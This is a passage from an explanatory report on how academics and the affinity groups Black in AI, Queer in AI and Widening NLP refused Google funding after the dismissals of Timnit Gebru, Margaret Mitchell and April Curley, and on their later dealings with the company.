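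Some academics rejected the idea on principle. An AI professor who had taken Google's money in the past told Vincent anonymously that he could see no coherent position that allowed taking money from the US Department of Defense but not from Google, given what the department did around the world. He thought academics would always have to turn to compromising sources. This is a difficulty for anyone who, like Chidambaram, refuses money as a matter of conscience, because they ought to hold other funders to the same standard. It is less of a problem for Stark, who was trying to support particular people and get a particular company to change, and could do that without claiming that Google was the worst funder available.

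Another anonymous researcher said that working in an industry laboratory always means trading academic freedom for other benefits. The researcher argued that other companies had also treated researchers callously, giving the example of Microsoft, which abruptly closed a Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014 and dismissed more than 50 leading computer scientists. Many of the people Vincent interviewed thought better public funding was the only lasting answer.

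The people who gave up jobs or career plans sacrificed the most. David Baker, a director of engineering who had joined Google in 2004, resigned over Gebru's treatment although he said he loved the work. Deb Raji, a researcher on AI accountability and a friend of Gebru's, gave up the idea of working in industry and chose an academic career. Google lost an experienced manager when Baker resigned, whereas it could offer the $60,000 that Stark refused to someone else.

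### Google's answer

At the staff meeting in February 2021, an employee asked Dean about outside researchers who said they would now read Google's papers with more scepticism. Dean replied that the best way to regain their trust was to keep publishing cutting-edge work in many areas, including responsible AI.

This would have been a good answer to people who thought Google's research was poor, but good papers could not settle Kress-Gazit's doubt about what the company left out. Reuters had seen correspondence in which a senior manager told one paper's author to "take great care to strike a positive tone". To resolve that doubt, researchers outside Google would have needed to know what changes reviewers had requested and which papers they had stopped.

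Google defended its review process in a statement to The Verge, saying that social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and advisers on policy and privacy took part and had improved many papers. That may well be true, but the statement gave outsiders no way to check the results. Vincent reported that the people angry with Google wanted real transparency about reviews and a public apology to Gebru.

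Other academics continued to seek Google funding. Google lists researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and ETH Zurich among the winners of its Academic Research Award, a later grant scheme.

### What Stark and the others did next

Stark found other money for similar work. In December 2021, nine months after he refused Google's award, Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council gave him a two-year grant to study emotion AI in hiring systems (Yin, 2021, *Can machines really read our emotions?*). The subject was very close to that of the project he had described to Google, though it may not have been the same project. In 2023 the council awarded a grant for his work with a colleague, Joanna Redden, on software that predicts homelessness. In 2024 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research chose him as one of ten scholars from 285 applicants and gave him $100,000 (Elshorafa,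 2024).

Stark's refusal does not seem to have held back his research for long. His experience fits the view that public funding makes it easier to refuse Google's money. But most applicants for the $100,000 award did not receive it, and a researcher without Stark's record could not have counted on replacing Google's money so quickly.

He does not appear to have publicly explained the refusal again or said whether Google has met his conditions. In his interview with Elshorafa, he was still worried that a few companies, run by a small and "not very diverse" group, controlled AI development. Dean, one of the leaders he had wanted to reflect on the decision, left Google in 2026, as TechFinitive's *Google AI shakeup is good news for all of us* reported. It is unclear whether Kress-Gazit, Niekum or Chidambaram later worked with the company or took its money.

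Stark and Madaio, a Google employee, were two of the four programme chairs for FAccT 2026, according to the conference's list of organisers. The chairs ran the reviewing process together and wrote the account of it that describes the missing reviewers. This may not be a change of mind, because Stark's letter was about working with Google Research as an organisation, and he and Madaio were both serving the conference. He had also expressed solidarity with Gebru and Mitchell's teammates who stayed at Google, so he had never proposed to shun everyone who worked there. Eight of the area chairs that year listed Google as their employer. Raji, by then at Berkeley, and Mitchell, who had moved to the AI company Hugging Face, were also area chairs.

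## Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP end their Google sponsorship

On 10 May 2021, two months after Google offered Luke Stark his grant, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP announced that they would take no more money from the company. All three are affinity groups, which are organisations for under-represented researchers. Much of their work is holding workshops at the big AI conferences and helping people attend. *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (The Next Web, 2021) reports that none of the three had turned down a corporate sponsor before.

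### The three groups

Black in AI had the closest connection to the dispute, because Gebru co-founded it. At NeurIPS in 2016, she counted six Black people, including herself, among 5,500 attendees. She and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe set up the group the following year, according to its website. It pays for Black researchers to attend conferences and mentors students applying to graduate school. Deb Raji had been thinking of leaving AI until she came across the group's 2017 workshop, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Strengthening AI Diversity*. She gave up on a career in industry after Gebru's exit.

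Queer in AI also began at NeurIPS in 2016, as an informal meetup for LGBTQIA+ researchers (VentureBeat's *Why you can’t just take pictures at the Queer in AI workshop*). One of its founders, Raphael Gontijo Lopes, worked at Google Brain. The group had no obvious formal tie to Gebru or Mitchell, but Arjun Subramonian, one of its main organisers, said research by Gebru and Joy Buolamwini showed them how badly AI could fail Black women (The Good Robot's podcast interview *Queer Approaches to AI and Computing with Arjun Subramonian*).

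Widening NLP grew out of a 2016 conversation, at a conference in Berlin, about the shortage of women and minorities in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It has held a workshop every year since 2017. *The 5th Widening NLP Workshop* (WiNLP, 2021) lists Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", on that year's programme committee. WiNLP (2024) lists Mitchell on its 2022–2025 advisory board. She was not on the 2021 board, so she probably joined after the group had broken with Google.

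### April Curley's dismissal

The three groups were also protesting Google's treatment of April Christina Curley, whom it had hired in 2014 to recruit from historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs). Google dismissed her on 11 September 2020, nearly three months before Gebru's exit, and she described her experience on Twitter that December.

Curley wrote that Google screened out applicants from universities it did not recognise and that its engineers left insulting comments about HBCU candidates. She said a senior manager had called her Baltimore accent a disability that she should disclose to colleagues. By her account, she brought in more than 300 Black and Brown students as engineers, but managers refused her promotions, cut her pay and fired her to shut her up. Google said it disagreed with her description of her termination and that commenting on her claims would be inappropriate,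 according to Fox Business' *Former Google diversity recruiter claims manager told her that her Baltimore accent*.

Google also said it had hired graduates from 19 HBCUs in 2019. Curley replied that she and two other Black women on her team deserved the credit. She quoted what she said was a 2014 internal report, which concluded that HBCU computer science departments were "not graduating strong technical talent". Google told CNN that it had no comment on earlier proposals (KEYT's *Google CEO and HBCU leaders discuss talent pipeline for Black tech workers*). Neither side disputed that Google had started to hire more from these colleges, but they disagreed about why Curley lost her job, which Google did not explain.

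HBCU 20x20, which helps Black students find jobs and internships, cancelled its partnership with Google as soon as Curley's posts appeared. Early in 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and seven other senior managers met online for an hour with the presidents of five HBCUs and discussed hiring and training. Harry Williams, who arranged the meeting, said that nobody discussed Gebru's or Curley's allegations because these were a "personnel matter". Curley sued Google in 2022, claiming that it pushed Black employees into badly paid jobs with no prospects (Nayak, 2022, *Not ‘Googly’ enough*).

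### The joint statement

In their statement, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) condemned Google for dismissing Gebru and Mitchell. They said the dismissals had disrupted both women's lives and held back the Ethical AI team. They adopted Gebru's account of her exit and did not mention Google's claim that she had resigned. They also called Curley's dismissal a step backward for recruiting Black engineers, and expressed support for "countless others" whose cases had attracted less attention.

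The groups mainly argued that taking money from Google would conflict with their purpose until the company addressed "the harm they've caused by undermining both inclusion and critical research". They existed to bring more people from their communities into AI, but also to create safe environments for them and protect them from mistreatment.

The groups asked Google to:

- make the changes that Google Walkout had demanded, as a start;
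- protect research integrity and transparency, and allow research critical of its own products;
- hire people from a wider range of backgrounds and support their work;
- respect the control of Indigenous and minority communities over their data.

The three groups did not say whether they meant the demands in Google Walkout's December petition or the stricter ones in its March letter. They also did not promise to take Google's money again if it met the demands. Their condition was that Google address the harm, and like Stark, they would judge for themselves when it had done so.

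The three groups invited Google's leaders to meet with their own. They wrote that a meeting in good faith would be a first step towards recognising the effect of Google's decision on their communities.

The statement may not have covered DeepMind, Google's sister company. The groups first questioned their relationship with "Google Research", then referred only to "Google", and never mentioned DeepMind. At least one of the groups was used to treating the two companies separately. Black in AI (2020) listed Google and DeepMind individually among the top-tier sponsors of its workshop on 7 December 2020, five days after Gebru learned that she no longer worked at Google. Gebru, Mitchell and Curley had also all worked for Google, not DeepMind. It therefore seems more likely that the groups meant to refuse sponsorship only from Google, as FAccT had done.

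### What the groups gave up

Google had given Queer in AI $20,000 and Widening NLP $15,000 in the previous year, The Next Web reported. The amount Google gave Black in AI is unclear.

These sums are small compared with the $75,000 that DeepMind paid FAccT in 2022, but they mattered more to the groups that received them. FAccT could have held a basic conference that year without any sponsors, partly because it charged registration fees, whereas Widening NLP's workshop was free to attend. WiNLP says in its *Sponsor Policy* that about 95% of its 2021 event costs went on travel, lodging, registration and internet access for presenters, attendees and volunteers, and the other 5% on hosting, translation and captions. If it lost a sponsor, it would therefore have had to cut mainly the support it gave to the people it was set up to help.

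In 2022, Widening NLP charged companies with more than 5,000 employees $20,000 for its top sponsorship tier and companies with fewer than 500 employees $5,000. At those rates, it would have needed three small companies in the top tier to replace Google's $15,000.

The best comparison for Google's $20,000 to Queer in AI is the group's fund for graduate school application fees. Subramonian said about $72,000 in donations had helped around 100 applicants in one year, or roughly $720 each. At that rate, Google's money would have covered about 28 people, although there is no evidence that it went to this fund. A third of the people the fund helped said the money had kept them from skipping groceries or bills.

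Black in AI was better protected against the loss of Google's money. The MacArthur Foundation had given it $150,000 in 2019 and $300,000 over two years from 2020, and the Ford Foundation was another top-tier sponsor. The pandemic also reduced the effect of the loss in 2021. Widening NLP held a hybrid workshop that November and spent some of its travel money on registration fees and faster internet connections. These cost less than travel, so the money helped more people.

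### Whether they should have kept the money

The case for keeping the money is that refusing it saved Google a trivial amount and left less help for students who could not afford a flight or an application fee. Some members would also have liked to work for Google. Subramonian, who had worked on AI ethics at large technology companies, said that these companies could pay people to research their own communities, work that universities often undervalued. A group could have taken the money and told its members that it was not recommending Google as an employer. Widening NLP later adopted a similar disclaimer for sponsors' events.

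However, sponsors of these groups are buying access to recruits. Widening NLP's sponsors get a recruiting table, places at a networking lunch and the contact details of participants who agree to share them. Subramonian said that Queer in AI rejects sponsors it does not want to send its members to work for. The recruiting makes the groups' refusal easier to justify than FAccT's, because they were complaining about how Google treated the sort of people they would be introducing to it. A disclaimer does little to protect someone who takes a job there anyway.

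The argument is harder to apply consistently. The groups did not explain why Google was a worse place to send people than their other sponsors, and Subramonian harshly criticised large technology companies in general. The cases of Gebru, Mitchell and Curley were better documented than most, which is a reason to act on them, but acting on the best-documented cases also favours companies whose former employees keep quiet.

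Queer in AI had another complaint that was not in the joint statement. Google Scholar, the company's search engine for academic papers, still showed some transgender authors under their former names. Subramonian told The Good Robot that Google, citing accuracy, had refused to let authors change their names themselves. It had proposed that they ask their publishers to make the change, which Google Scholar would then pick up. Subramonian objected that publishers were slow to respond and that the process could expose people to violence. Subramonian called the issue "another big reason" for the break, so Queer in AI may have wanted more from Google than the joint statement required.

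### Dealings with Google since 2021

There is no public sign that the proposed meeting took place, and it is unclear whether Google replied to the invitation. Subramonian described discussions with the company about Google Scholar but did not mention a meeting about Gebru, Mitchell or Curley.

Black in AI continued to seek other corporate sponsors. It planned "sponsorship sessions" for its December 2021 workshop, according to *Black in AI Workshop* (Nandutu, Abdul-Rashid et al., 2021). Two years later, it listed five foundations and three companies, Etsy, GSK and Microsoft, as funders (Black in AI, 2023). Google and DeepMind were absent, which fits a continued refusal. But of the 11 companies that had sponsored the 2020 workshop, only Microsoft remained. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Nvidia were also gone, so Google's absence may have had nothing to do with the protest.

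In June 2025 Black in AI paused its travel grants and its NeurIPS workshop for the year. Its *BAI's NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program* (2025) credits corporate sponsors and philanthropists with helping more than 600 people attend conferences, and says the group wanted to find a sustainable model. It also refers to "the priorities of our supporters", which may hint at trouble with funding. The pause came four years after the break with Google, and nothing suggests that the break caused it. It is unclear whether Google or DeepMind gave Black in AI any money in 2022, or from 2024 to 2026.

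The strongest hint that Google returned as a sponsor comes from **Queer in AI**. At NeurIPS in 2025 it held a joint event with Women in ML and LatinX in AI, and the programme included a session called "Google Talk" (NeurIPS's *Google Talk* (2025)). A slot named after a company usually means that the company is a sponsor, but the other two organisations had not signed the 2021 statement, and either could have brought Google in. Still, Queer in AI was by then willing to share an event with the company. NeurIPS's *Sponsor Booth Networking Session* (2024) records that Queer in AI held its own networking session at sponsors' booths the year before, but does not name the sponsors. It is unclear whether Google paid Queer in AI directly in any year up to 2026.

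Of the three groups, only Widening NLP clearly adopted a general sponsorship policy after the refusal. Under the rules it wrote for 2022, the group starts each year with its previous sponsors and adds new nominations. If more than one board member or organiser is worried about a company, the board and chairs discuss it and the organisers vote. The policy gives two thresholds for rejecting a sponsor, a majority in one place and two-thirds in another. If a company is proposed after the main selection, a single objection from a board member or chair rules it out until the following year.

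The policy does not mention Google or the 2021 statement. Google was a previous sponsor, so if the organisers applied the rules literally, they would have put it back on the list automatically and kept it there unless enough people voted against it. Widening NLP's boycott could therefore have ended without a specific decision to end it.

It is unclear whether Google continued to sponsor Widening NLP (WiNLP). The group held a "Sponsors' Lunch" in 2022, and WiNLP (2025) thanks Apple for hosting a mentorship session as a sponsor, but neither shows whether Google was a sponsor. Google's employees remained welcome throughout. WiNLP (2023) lists speakers from Google Research and Google DeepMind, and *The 9th Widening NLP Workshop* (WiNLP, 2025) lists a Google employee among that year's organising chairs.

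The workshop was still running in 2026, though with less generous support. The 2022 policy referred to guaranteeing travel and registration for at least one author per submission. WiNLP (2026) offers "a limited number" of travel grants and encourages authors to look for local funding. The return to in-person travel and a rise in submissions, from 52 in 2021 to 76 in 2025, could explain the reduced support even without the loss of Google's $15,000.

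### Google's 2025 funding list

By 2025 Google may itself have been withdrawing from groups like these. Google publishes a list of the organisations that receive its most substantial contributions. Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, reported in *Google’s Disappearing DEI Groups* (2025) that Google had removed 214 names from the list early that year and added 101. Of the organisations removed, 58 were concerned with diversity, equity and inclusion, but only 15 of those added were.

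The watchdog's report names four of the 58, and Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP are not among them. The report doesn't show whether the three were among the other 54, or were ever on the list. One of the four, the National Network to End Domestic Violence, received $75,000 from Google in 2024, and a workshop sponsorship of $15,000 or $20,000 may have been too small to count as substantial.

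Tech Transparency Project could not tell whether Google had stopped funding the groups removed from the list or had only stopped disclosing its support. Google told CNBC that the recipients change from year to year depending on where its contributions will have the most impact. The company had also ended its diversity-related hiring goals after Donald Trump returned to office, moving further from what the three groups had asked for on hiring.
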